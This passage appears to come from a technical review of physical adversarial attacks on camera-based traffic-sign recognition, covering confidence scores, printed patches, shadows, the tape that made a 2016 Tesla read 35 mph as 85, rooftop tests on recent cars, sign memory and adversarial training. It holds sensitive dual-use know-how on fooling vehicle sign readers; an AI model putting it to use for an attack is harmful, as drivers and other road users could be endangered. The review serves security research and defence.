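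$$\frac{p_{80}}{p_{30}} = e^{\,z_{80} - z_{30}}$$

At the start, the logit for 80 is 3 lower than the logit for 30, so the confidence score for 80 is about a twentieth of the score for 30. At the end, the logit for 80 is 1 higher, so its score is about 2.7 times the score for 30.

The classifier always predicts a class that scores above 0.5, because the other classes' scores add up to less than 0.5. If the true class scores below 0.5, the prediction depends on how the rest is divided among the other classes, so an attack that only lowers the true class's score, like the shadow search or the edge patch, may still leave it with the highest score.

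A simple threshold uses only the highest score, which in this example falls from 0.95 to 0.49 and then climbs back to 0.72. With a threshold of 0.6, the system would reject the reading only near the tie, over a little less than a quarter of the range of strengths. It would accept the fully altered sign as an 80. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would stop that error, but it would also discard the correct reading at half strength, where the highest score is also 0.72.

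An attack can therefore have three different outcomes:

| Outcome | Example | Effect of a 0.6 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, lower confidence | 30 at 0.72 | Accepts it, but would discard the correct answer at 0.55 |
| Wrong label, low confidence | 80 at 0.52 | Rejects the error |
| Wrong label, high confidence | 80 at 0.72 | Accepts the error |

When the system rejects a low-scoring reading, the car has no new speed limit and may keep using the old one. An attacker who only wants to hide a sign could therefore succeed by lowering the correct label's score below the threshold.

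### Falling confidence on a small test vehicle

*Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) measured how far printed patches lower the confidence of a correct label. The tests used a QCar, a small research vehicle with a camera and an onboard computer, running YOLOv5n, a compact version of the YOLO detector. The target was a stop sign between 0.30 and 0.90 m away.

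A naturalistic patch looks like a picture of something ordinary instead of random noise. To make one, the researchers used BigGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers $z$ into a picture, here of a peacock, a dog or a bear. They pasted the picture onto stop signs in training images and adjusted $z$ to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{det}} + \lambda_{\text{tv}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{tv}}$$

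The first term is high when the detector is confident that it sees a stop sign. The second penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which print badly, and $\lambda_{\text{tv}}$ sets its weight. They designed the patches on a larger detector, YOLOv5m, so the attack had to transfer to the one on the vehicle. They had trained both detectors on the same images, so transfer was easier than it would be to an unknown car's detector.

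The average confidence in "stop" at 0.30 m was 0.78 with no patch. The table shows the average with each patch at that distance, including plain squares as a control. The small, medium and large patches covered about 6%, 11% and 14% of the camera image.

| Patch | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Black square | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Peacock | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
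| Dog | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Bear | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The clearest evidence that the design matters comes from the small patches. Plain squares of that size had almost no effect, while the animal pictures lowered the score by 0.13 to 0.22. With large patches, a white square alone produced at least three-quarters of the drop, so most of the effect probably came from covering the sign. At 0.60 m, a large black square lowered the score more than any large animal picture did. At 0.90 m, no animal picture changed the score by more than about 0.02.

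The score also changed without any patch, from 0.71 at 0.38 m to 0.90 at 0.90 m. A threshold of 0.75 would reject a typical reading of the clean sign at the shorter distance and accept one at the longer distance. With the large animal pictures, the average score would fall below a threshold of 0.5, but with the large plain squares it would stay just above.

These averages cover 15 seconds of video at each of three patch positions, so they don't show how often the detector would have missed the sign. D'Urso and colleagues also give no scores for other classes. YOLOv5 scores each class separately instead of using softmax, so a lower score for "stop" doesn't have to raise the score for another sign. The likely danger in this test is a missed stop sign, and the results give little evidence about whether a patch could make a detector misread one speed limit as another.

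### Wrong answers with high scores

Few papers publish confidence scores for shadowed or patched speed-limit signs. Zhong and colleagues report only labels and shares of frames for their videos, so when their classifier read the 25 sign as 35, its confidence in 35 could have been 0.45 or 0.99. Their second search looked for the most confident wrong answer, which should have raised that score. Kühr and colleagues report which wrong labels their spinning infrared display caused on a 30 km/h sign, but not the scores.

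The best available comparison uses the five other signs that LISA-CNN misread in Etim and Szefer's test with shadows. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) reports LISA-CNN's scores for clean Street View images of the same five types of sign. The table compares the two sets of scores.

| Sign | Score for the correct label, clean | Wrong label under the shadow | Score for the wrong label |
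|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.85 | Pedestrian crossing | 0.85 |
| Yield | 0.68 | Turn right | 0.78 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 0.87 | Merge | 0.91 |
| Merge | 0.77 | Pedestrian crossing | 0.94 |
| Turn right | 0.95 | Pedestrian crossing | 0.83 |

The wrong answers scored 0.86 on average, compared with 0.82 for the correct ones. A threshold low enough to accept all five clean signs would also accept all five errors. A threshold of 0.80 would catch only the error on the yield sign and reject the correct readings of the clean yield and merge signs. Five signs are a very small sample, and the two papers may have used different photographs or separately trained copies of the network. But the overlap is large enough to show that a threshold on this classifier's scores offers little protection against shadows.

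*Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* also shows that one type of attack can cause errors with both high and low confidence scores. In nine versions of the attack on a stop sign, LISA-CNN's predictions included "speed limit 25", "speed limit 45", "yield" and "signal ahead", with scores from 0.33 to 0.82. A threshold of 0.6 would reject some of these errors, but none of those on the pedestrian-crossing sign, which the network classified as "stop ahead" every time with scores from 0.82 to 0.94.

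### A roadside board that became a direction sign

Confident errors also happen without an attacker. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes Edge-TSR, a sign-recognition system that runs on a small computer suitable for a car. In tests on video from Indian roads at night, the system labelled a large decorative blue board with writing on it as a direction sign, with a confidence of 0.89.

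Edge-TSR detects signs in every third frame, tracks them, and passes each crop to a ResNet-50 classifier with 41 classes. For each tracked object, the system stores the last five labels and their scores. It locks a label $c$ when:

$$\text{Count}(c) \geq 3 \quad \text{and} \quad \bar{s}_c > 0.6$$

Here $\text{Count}(c)$ is how many of the five labels are $c$, and $\bar{s}_c$ is their average confidence. The 0.6 threshold controls only locking, so the system can still output a label with a lower score but won't lock it. Once the system has locked a label for a real sign, it switches only if another label appears at least three times with an average confidence more than 0.05 higher.

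This rule helps with brief mistakes but could prolong a confident one. If the board's average stayed at 0.89, another label would need an average above 0.94 to replace "direction". Mishra and colleagues expect the system to lock the wrong label in this case. They also show two less familiar boards that it labelled "direction" at 0.52 and 0.50, but those scores are too low to pass the threshold, so the label wouldn't lock. The system labelled another unfamiliar board "unknown" at 0.91, so it can sometimes recognise a board outside its usual classes.

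Mishra and colleagues publish a single frame as their example and do not count how many errors had such high scores, but they describe confident misclassification as the main type of failure on their video of unfamiliar signs. The system correctly labeled only 37.05% of the signs in that video, compared with 75.33% in dense city traffic.

Their tests of the locking rule also show the danger of relying on confidence alone. Without any memory of earlier frames, accuracy in dense traffic was 64.75%. Locking labels based on confidence, with no vote count, lowered accuracy to 62.64% because the system kept the first confident label even when it was wrong. Requiring repeated agreement as well raised accuracy to 75.33%.

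Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Real-Life Traffic Sign Alteration on YOLOv7*, found similar errors with a four-class detector. It labelled a red octagon with the text "KFC" as a stop sign, with more than 80% confidence. It gave a similar score to a green octagon with the word "STOP", though many drivers would probably obey that sign too. On real stop signs, confidence fell as simulated snow covered more of the surface. Snow over the top of the octagon could make the detector miss the sign completely, while the same amount at the bottom did not.

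### What a confidence score means

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. For every score $c$, this means:

$$\Pr(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = c) = c$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label, $y$ is the true label and $\hat{p}$ is the predicted label's score. If a calibrated classifier labels 1,000 signs with a score of 0.9 each, about 900 of those labels should be correct.

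Softmax scores add up to 1 whether or not they match the classifier's accuracy. Kühr and colleagues found very different scores from two networks for the same sign. With their infrared display switched off, both networks read the 30 km/h sign correctly in every image, but average confidence was 99.95% for ResNet-50 and 67.24% for ConvNeXt small. ConvNeXt small's confidence was therefore far too low on these images. A threshold of 0.7 would reject many of its correct readings while hardly affecting ResNet-50, so a threshold chosen for one network may be useless for another.

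Even perfectly calibrated scores are accurate only on average, over a particular set of images. Suppose a classifier gives 10,000 ordinary signs a score of 0.95 and reads 9,500 of them correctly. It is well calibrated on those signs, but an attacker can look for images that resemble the 500 it misread. A score of 0.95 is then a poor guide to the chance that the altered sign's label is right.

Ordinary driving can also differ from the images used to check calibration. Mishra and colleagues tested three recognition models on full videos and on photographs selected from them, which left out frames with severe glare or blur. The models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the videos on a standard measure of detection quality. Confidence scores that match accuracy on the selected photographs could easily be too high on the road.

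### Why unfamiliar objects can get high scores

A softmax classifier divides a total score of 1 among the classes it knows. If none of them means "something else", it divides the whole score among traffic signs even when the picture shows a shop sign. A class's score therefore measures how well it fits compared with the other classes, not how well it fits overall.

Softmax scores depend only on the differences between logits. In the invented classifier, logits of 6, 3 and 1 give 30 a score of 0.95, and logits of 1, −2 and −4 give it exactly the same score. The second image might contain much weaker evidence for every class, but the score would not reflect that.

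An unfamiliar object can also contain strong evidence for one class. Mishra and colleagues think this happened with the roadside board, because its blue rectangle and white writing closely resembled the direction signs in the training images. The classifier had learned features that separate direction signs from the other 40 classes, but not necessarily from decorative boards.

Mishra and colleagues suggest adding a test for unfamiliar inputs based on energy, though they did not try it. The energy of an image is:

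$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

A low energy means at least one logit is high. In the invented example, logits of 6, 3 and 1 give an energy of about −6.1, while logits of 1, −2 and −4 give about −1.1. The system could reject the second image even though both images have the same confidence scores.

But energy has a similar weakness to confidence. If an attack leaves 30 with a logit of 3.5 and raises 80 to 6, the energy is again about −6.1, and the classifier reads 80 with a score of 0.92. An energy test would help most with objects that resemble none of the known signs, so it may not help with the blue board, which closely resembled one.

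### What temperature scaling and uncertainty estimates can fix

Temperature scaling is a simple way to improve calibration after training. It divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Engineers choose $T$ using labelled images the network did not train on. A value above 1 makes the scores less extreme, which helps an overconfident network. A value below 1 raises the winning score, which would help ConvNeXt small on the clean signs above.

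Temperature scaling never corrects a wrong label, because the class with the highest logit stays the same. With $T = 2$, the invented classifier gives the clean 30 sign a score of 0.77 instead of 0.95, and gives the fully altered sign's wrong label 0.56 instead of 0.72. A threshold of 0.6 would now reject the error, but it would also reject the correct reading of the sign altered at half strength, which drops from 0.72 to 0.57. In this example, raising the threshold to 0.8 on the original scores has the same effect. Temperature scaling makes the scores easier to interpret, but it adds no evidence about whether the sign has been altered.

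Comparing the outputs of an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks that classify the same image, can add some evidence about uncertainty. If one network classifies a sign as 30 and another as 80, the system can treat the result as uncertain even if both have high confidence scores.

The results of Kühr and colleagues suggest that comparing two networks' answers would catch some attacks and miss others. When their 30 cm display showed a full circle in front of the 30 km/h sign at 15 m, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt small both misread every frame. Their most common answers differed, though ("no passing" and "no vehicles"), so a comparison would often have revealed a problem. With a 10 cm display at the same distance, both networks again misread every frame, but their most common answer was the same, "no vehicles". Agreement between them would then have made the error look more reliable.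 Networks that learn from the same images can share weaknesses, and an attacker can also design an alteration to fool several networks at once.

### How published scores help an attacker

Confidence scores also help an attacker who cannot see inside the network, and the shadow search depends on them. In the invented example, the label stays at 30 until the alteration reaches three-quarters of its full strength, so an attacker who sees only labels learns just that the first few steps failed. If the attacker can also see the score for 30 fall from 0.95 to 0.72, they know that the alteration is working and can continue in the same direction.

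Hiding the scores, or rounding them heavily, would make such a search harder. But Kühr and colleagues found effective positions for their display using only the predicted labels. They simulated the display at many points on a sign, varied its brightness, size and viewing angle, and counted how often the classifier was wrong at each point. In the physical test, a full circle at the position this method chose on a stop sign made both ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt small misread every frame at 10 m. When the same display was outside the recommended areas, ResNet-50 misread 5.26% of frames and ConvNeXt small misread none.

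An attacker who counts labels needs many more images than one who follows a score. This matters if the attacker has to test each image on someone else's system, but much less if they have a substitute model, because they can run as many tests as needed and see all of its scores.

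## What happens when the attacks are tried on production cars

An attacker can usually see only which sign a production car displays, so researchers have designed their attacks on substitute models. Only a few teams have tried these attacks on real cars, with success rates ranging from 0% to 100% depending on the car, the sign and the attack.

### Altered speed signs on a test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman International's automotive security unit reported what they believed was the first successful physical attack on a commercial traffic-sign recognition system. They chose speed-limit signs because most commercial systems at the time could not recognise any other kind.

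They started from the method of Sitawarin and colleagues, who had fixed their random changes of perspective, brightness and resolution before the optimisation began. The Harman program drew new ones at every step, so with 3,000 steps and 32 changes per step, the optimisation covered about 96,000 variations. The team also added a penalty for colour, because a coloured spot on a mostly black and white sign would look suspicious:

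$$L_{gs} = \frac{1}{2HW}\Big(\lVert \varepsilon_R - \varepsilon_G \rVert_2 + \lVert \varepsilon_R - \varepsilon_B \rVert_2\Big)$$

Here $\varepsilon_R$, $\varepsilon_G$ and $\varepsilon_B$ are the changes to the red, green and blue channels, and $H$ and $W$ are the image's height and width. Darkening a white pixel by 40 in all three channels turns it grey and adds nothing to the penalty, while lowering only green and blue by 40 turns it reddish and raises the penalty. The finished signs have grey smudges that the team thinks could pass for wear or sun damage.

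Morgulis and colleagues at first expected fewer than 5% of their signs to work on a car, and printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive. They therefore showed about 1,500 candidates on a TV screen, photographed them from various angles at 7 to 15 m, and ran the photographs through a second network that had not been used to design the signs. Each candidate's score was the share of camera positions at which this network misread it, counting only positions where the network read the clean sign correctly. About 100 candidates scored above 0.9, and the team hand-picked some of these to print, partly based on how visible the changes were.

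The team placed the altered signs it had printed, along with some clean ones, around a test track in the Negev desert and drove an unnamed car past them for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h in changing daylight. At each altered sign, the car's traffic-sign recognition system reported the correct limit, reported the wrong limit that the team had chosen, reported nothing, or froze for about a minute. The team counted the chosen wrong limit and the freeze as successes. About 40% of the altered signs succeeded, and these caused the same reaction in almost every lap.

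The 40% success rate applies to a carefully selected group of signs. If the team had printed 30 of the 1,500 candidates, for example, 12 successes would be less than 1% of all the candidates. The 40% also includes the freezes, so the share of signs that made the car report a wrong limit was probably lower. The test is still direct evidence that an attacker can choose a wrong speed limit in advance and get a commercial system to report it at ordinary driving speeds.

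### A strip of tape and a 2016 Tesla

The best-known test used a much simpler alteration. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes how researchers at the security company McAfee first reproduced published sticker attacks on a classifier they had built and connected to a webcam. The classifier still read a 35 mph sign correctly when they covered part of it or placed stickers at random, but specially designed stickers made it read 45.

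The researchers then tried their stickers on a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X. Both cars had Tesla's first generation of Autopilot hardware, with a camera system built around Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip. The Model X read the 35 sign as 85. The researchers reduced the number of stickers from four, expecting the effect to disappear, but the car still displayed 85 with only one strip of black electrical tape. The strip was about 5 cm long and extended the middle of the 3.

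The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) reports that the team tested the Model X 125 times over four days with various arrangements of stickers. They used the single strip of tape in 43 of these tests, and the car read the sign as 85 in 25 of those 43, or 58%. If the 43 tests were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 72%.

When the driver double-tapped a lever to switch on Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, the car adopted the misread limit of 85 mph as its target speed and began to accelerate. The driver braked at about 50 mph. A McAfee spokesperson told The Register that the camera did not misread the sign every time, but that whenever it did, the cruise control adopted the wrong speed.

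McAfee informed Tesla of the results on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October. Both companies expressed interest, but neither announced plans to fix the cars already on the road. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*, Tesla acknowledged the findings and said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. Mobileye replied that more recent versions of its camera handled such cases. *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) also reports that Mobileye argued the tape could fool a human driver and said it had designed the system to assist a driver, not to support autonomous driving.

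Mobileye's first argument matters because a person should still be able to read an adversarial example correctly. McAfee writes that many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration, but those people could have read either 35 or 85. A test with drivers who saw the sign only briefly could settle the matter, but neither company describes one.

The result applies to an old camera. Tesla used the EyeQ3 only from September 2014 to October 2016, according to *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* (Stumpf, 2020). The attack did not fool Mobileye's latest camera in a 2020 vehicle, but McAfee calls this testing "very limited". Other car makers also used the EyeQ3, and Stumpf found no sign that anyone had repeated the test on their cars. He estimates that up to 5.7 million vehicles had the chip. The Register puts the number above 40 million, but McAfee gives that figure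 for Mobileye's camera system in general.

### Four recent cars and three published attacks

Wang and colleagues ran a broader test on four car models from 2023 and 2024, drawn from a list of five (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson). Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they do not reveal which four they tested and call the cars C1 to C4. C1 recognised stop signs, C3 and C4 recognised speed limits, and C2 recognised both.

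Their attacks tried to hide a sign so that the car would not recognise it. None tried to make a car read one speed limit as another, and none used shadows. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about attacks that change the speed limit a car reads.

The team chose three published patch attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests: a version of RP2 for detectors, SIB from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019), and FTE from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). FTE had also fooled one unnamed commercial vehicle in its designers' test. None of the three had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. Under the original test conditions, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE performed about as well as the originals, while the rebuilt SIB succeeded more often (84.5% compared with 60.5%).

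They designed each attack on two substitute models, the one-stage detector YOLOv5 and the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN. This produced six patch designs for a stop sign and six for a 25 mph sign. C2 could read both signs and the other cars could read one each, so there were five car-sign pairs and 30 combinations of car, sign and patch.

The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, in light of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. The team drove each car towards the sign from about 50 m away at 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof. They repeated each combination three times and judged success by the car's display. C2, C3 and C4 show a new speed limit only when the car is halfway past the sign, so an attack on a speed-limit sign succeeded if the limit did not appear at that point. An attack on a stop sign succeeded if the car did not display the sign before passing it.

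| Car | Sign | Runs recognised without a patch | Combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | 3 of 3 | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |

RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLOv5 both hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The other 28 combinations never worked, including all 18 with speed-limit signs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original researchers transferred the attacks between models.

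The original transfer rates also poorly predicted which attack would work on a car. FTE had the highest rate, at 89.8%, compared with 46.1% for SIB and 18.9% for RP2, but it was the only one of the three that failed on every car.

The cars could not have taken the correct sign from a digital map, because the signs stood temporarily on a roof that no map would include. Wang and colleagues also found no evidence in manuals or on websites that the four brands combine camera readings with other sources.

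Three runs per combination are very few, because an attack that succeeds in 63% of approaches would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues think a few more runs would not change the outcome, because each approach already gives the car several chances to detect the sign. They also say that 30 runs per combination would take so long that the lighting would change completely.

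Together, the 18 speed-limit failures put a rough upper limit on how often the attacks work. If each combination had an independent 15% chance of working, all 18 would fail only about 5% of the time, so a success rate much above 15% is unlikely. But the combinations share six patch designs and three cars, so they aren't fully independent, and the true upper limit is higher than 15%.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the TSR-equipped cars sold in the US in 2023. This seems too high, because they count every car sold by the five brands on their list but tested only one model from each of four. If the untested brand is Toyota, the largest of the five, the same calculation without it gives about 19%, which still assumes that all of a brand's models use the same system.

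### How long a car remembers a sign

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its location (spatial memorization). They parked each car, showed it a sign by the roadside for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. They then waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past where it had stood.

C2, C3 and C4 still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds in every run, even when it had been visible to them for only one second. C3 and C4 displayed the speed limit as they passed the spot where the sign had been, and so did C2 when tested with a speed limit. When tested with a stop sign, C2 kept it on the display until the car had passed the spot. C1 never kept its stop sign in memory for even 20 seconds.

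Sixty seconds is far longer than ordinary tracking lasts, so these three cars must have stored the sign's type and position. Storing them is useful for speed limits because a new limit applies only once the car has passed the sign, and a truck might block the camera's view just before then.

### Why memory makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake

Suppose a car has ten separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and a patch fools it with a probability of 0.9 each time. To hide the sign, the patch has to work on all ten occasions, because the car will remember the sign after a single detection. If the occasions are independent, the probability is:

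$$P_{\text{hide}} = 0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

Now suppose that the attacker wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. A single false detection is enough, so the attack fails only if it fails on all ten occasions:

$$P_{\text{false sign}} = 1 - 0.1^{10} \approx 0.9999999999$$

An attack with the same 90% success rate therefore hides a real sign in only about a third of approaches but makes a false one appear almost every time. An attack that works 20% of the time hides a real sign in about one in ten million approaches but still makes a false one appear in 89% of them.

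Independence is a strong assumption because an attack that works once is likely to work again a moment later, which is also why a vote over frames may not stop a shadow. If all ten occasions always had the same outcome, both attacks would succeed 90% of the time. Real attacks probably fall between these two cases, so memory should make a hiding attack harder, but perhaps by less than the formula suggests.

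Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two metrics that researchers can calculate from tests on ordinary models. They divide the distance $d$ over which the car could detect the sign into $n$ stretches and measure the share of frames in which the attack works in each one. A car travelling at speed $v$ needs at least time $t$ to memorise a sign, and covers the distance $vt$ in that time. The whole approach therefore contains $d/(vt)$ chances to memorise the sign, or $d/(nvt)$ in each stretch. The metrics for hiding attacks (SysHA) and for attacks that make a false sign appear (SysAA) are:

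$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_{\text{HA}}^{\,i}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}} \qquad\qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - f_{\text{AA}}^{\,i}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

Here $f_{\text{HA}}^{\,i}$ and $f_{\text{AA}}^{\,i}$ are the success rates of the hiding and appearing attacks in stretch $i$. When these rates are equal, SysAA is never lower than SysHA. With five stretches and a 50% success rate in each, hiding works in about 3% of approaches and a false sign appears in about 97%.

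Speed matters in these formulas because a slower car has more time to detect the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m at 5 mph, but only 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. If it needs one second to memorise a sign, an attack that blocks each one-second chance of detection 90% of the time would hide the sign in about 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 62% at 25 mph. The slow rooftop test therefore made hiding attacks especially difficult, and some that failed there might do better on a road. The low speed also makes the two successes against C2 more impressive. With 22 independent chances per approach, a patch would need to block each one about 99% of the time to have a 50% probability of hiding the sign in all three runs.

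### How memory changes the published success rates

Wang and colleagues printed the stop-sign attacks and measured them outdoors on research models at distances of up to 30 m. They calculated both the usual average over frames and the new metric. They tested each attack first on the kind of model its designers had used (white-box), then on six other models (transfer).

| Hiding attack | White-box, average over frames | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, average over frames | Transfer, SysHA |
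|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The white-box rates for RP2 and FTE fall sharply because each attack has distances at which it rarely hides the sign. RP2 hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 m but in only 10.0% of frames at 5 to 10 m. FTE hid it in 74.5% of frames at 25 to 30 m but in only 3.1% at 15 to 20 m. The usual average offsets these low rates with higher ones at other distances, but a car with spatial memorization remembers a sign it has detected, so the attack fails if the car detects the sign at any of these distances.

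RP2 and FTE have higher SysHA values in the transfer tests than in the white-box tests, where the attacker has more information. The transfer figures are averages over six models, so a few models that are easy to fool throughout the approach could raise them. RP2's transfer results were also more even, averaging at least 29.6% in every stretch of the approach.

The SysHA values depend heavily on how quickly a car can memorise a sign, but the experiments show only that one second is enough. Wang and colleagues averaged over three speeds from 25 to 35 mph and memorisation times from 0.05 to 1 second. For the white-box version of RP2 at 30 mph, their formula gives a success rate of about 15% if the car needs one second and about 2% if it needs half a second. The table is therefore stronger evidence that memory can sharply reduce the success of hiding attacks than it is of the exact success rate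 on any car.

Attacks that make a false stop sign appear show the opposite pattern. In the white-box test, SIB's hiding attack succeeded in about three times as many frames as its appearing attack. With memory included, the appearing attack had the higher success rate, at 87.6% compared with 45.1% for hiding. It also did better in the transfer tests, at 64.2% compared with 12.4%.

This also changes which improvements to an attack are worthwhile. SIB had introduced a nested pattern, with one part for long distances and another for short ones. When Wang and colleagues added it to RP2's appearing attack, the average per-frame success rate rose from below 70% to above 80%. The system-level rate rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler version already produced at least one false detection nearly every time the car approached.

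### Why some attacks transfer to cars and others don't

Spatial memorization cannot fully explain why the attacks failed on the four cars. C1 did not have it, yet resisted all six stop-sign attacks tried on it. C2 did have it, and was the only car that any attack fooled. If memorization were the main protection, C1 should have been easier to fool. The cars' recognition models probably differ too, but Wang and colleagues could not examine them because the systems are closed.

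Production systems can be easier to fool than research models. In its designers' tests, RP2 succeeded less than 20% of the time when transferred between research models, but it succeeded 100% of the time in one combination on C2. The McAfee team's own classifier withstood random stickers, while a single strip of tape fooled the 2016 Tesla. Wang and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may set their systems to avoid false alarms, which could make real signs easier to hide, or may use older models because new designs take years to reach production. They did not test either explanation.

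The number of attempts may explain part of the difference in results between the 2019 test-track trial and the 2024 rooftop trial. Morgulis and colleagues started with about 1,500 candidates and printed only those that had already fooled a second network from many angles. Wang and colleagues tested six designs for the speed-limit sign, without this selection step. If each design independently had a 5% chance of fooling a particular car, six designs would produce at least one success about 26% of the time, and 50 designs about 92% of the time. An attacker who can rent the same car model and test many signs in private might therefore succeed where a small fixed set of patches fails.

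The two tests also had different aims. The 2019 signs, which could be altered across their whole surface, were meant to make the car read another limit, while the 2024 patches were meant to make it read nothing. Other methods can still hide a speed limit from a car. *Trapped by Their Own Light* reports a success rate of at least 60% for its retroreflective film on two production cars at night.

### Which case a changed speed limit resembles

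An attack that makes a car read 25 as 35 has to suppress the correct reading, like the hiding attacks in the formulas, and produce a wrong one, like the false signs. In the earlier example with ten chances, the car might read 35 nine times and 25 once. The limit it displays would then depend on how its memory handles two different readings of the same sign.

Wang and colleagues discuss two possible designs. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work when the sign is furthest away. If each new reading replaces the old one, the attack has to work just before the car passes the sign. Either way, the outcome depends on a single moment, so an attack with a 90% chance of working at every moment would succeed in 90% of approaches, compared with 35% for hiding a sign and almost 100% for making a false one appear.

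The best attack would depend on whether a car keeps its first reading of a sign or its latest. The graffiti-style stickers of Eykholt and colleagues failed only in photographs taken from 10 feet or closer, so a similar pattern on a speed-limit sign would work best against a car that keeps its first reading. Ji and colleagues' edge patch worked better at short range, so it would work better against a car that keeps its latest reading. The cardboard shadow of Zhong and colleagues fooled a research classifier in every frame, so it could defeat both designs if a car's own model reacted the same way, but none of these car tests used a shadow.

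A car could also wait for several matching readings before it stores a limit, or keep the reading with the highest confidence. The attack would then have to produce the same wrong number repeatedly, or with high confidence.

The tests that did change a number don't show which design a car uses. The 2016 Tesla displayed 85 in 58% of the tests with tape, and the car on the Israeli track repeated the same errors lap after lap, but both results cover only the final reading, not the readings at each distance. It is still unclear whether spatial memorization protects a car against a changed speed limit or helps the attacker, and Wang and colleagues leave that question to future work.

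A variation of their parked-car experiment could test whether the car keeps its first reading or replaces it with a later one. Researchers could show the car a 25 sign, replace it with a 35 sign in the same place, remove that too, and then drive past to see which limit the car displays.

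## Defences and how far they have been tested

Defences can act at several points between the sign and the speed limit shown on the dashboard. Polarising filters change the light that reaches the camera. The other main proposals filter or repair the image, retrain the classifier, apply confidence thresholds to its scores, or compare its reading with information from outside the car. Researchers have tested most of these defences only on stored images, and the results depend heavily on whether the attacker could adapt the attack to the defence.

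### Attackers who know about the defence

An adaptive evaluation assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to get past it. A defence can look strong until it is tested this way. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* notes that more sophisticated attacks defeated many earlier defences soon after they were proposed.

An easier test reuses images altered to fool a different network. Such images often fail to fool the new network even when it has no defence. In the 2026 transfer test by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, for example, an ordinary ResNet-18 classified 61.4% of the shadowed German signs correctly.

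Zhong and colleagues retrained GTSRB-CNN to resist shadows and then ran the whole search again on the retrained network. Only 25.57% of the attacks failed. Their attacker could query the network, whereas the other attacker never saw it, so the two figures do not show that a network without a defence is safer than one trained against shadows.

Rerunning the same search is still not a fully adaptive test, because an attacker could also change the method, for example by using more corners, more queries or a kind of shadow that the defence handles badly.

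### Retraining on random shadows

The usual way to harden a network is adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. In its full form, the program finds the worst shadow for each image and adjusts the network's weights θ to cope with it:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\mathcal{V},\,k} \; L\big(f_\theta(\mathcal{S}(x, \mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{V}}, \mathcal{M}, k)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

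The loss $L$ is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low score. The inner maximum represents the attacker's search for the corners $\mathcal{V}$ and darkness $k$ that make $L$ largest.

Zhong and colleagues considered this too slow, because the search would have to run for every training image in every epoch (one pass through the training data). GTSRB has about 39,000 training images, and a successful search took 127 queries on average, so each epoch would need about 5 million queries. They drew a random triangle and a random k for each image instead, which replaces the maximum with an average:

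$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{V},\,k}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(\mathcal{S}(x, \mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{V}}, \mathcal{M}, k)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

They then attacked the retrained networks with shadows at k = 0.43.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attacks that failed | Queries per successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 99.63% | 1.73% | 91 |
| LISA-CNN, retrained | 99.56% | 40.93% | 850 |
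| GTSRB-CNN | 99.00% | 9.53% | 127 |
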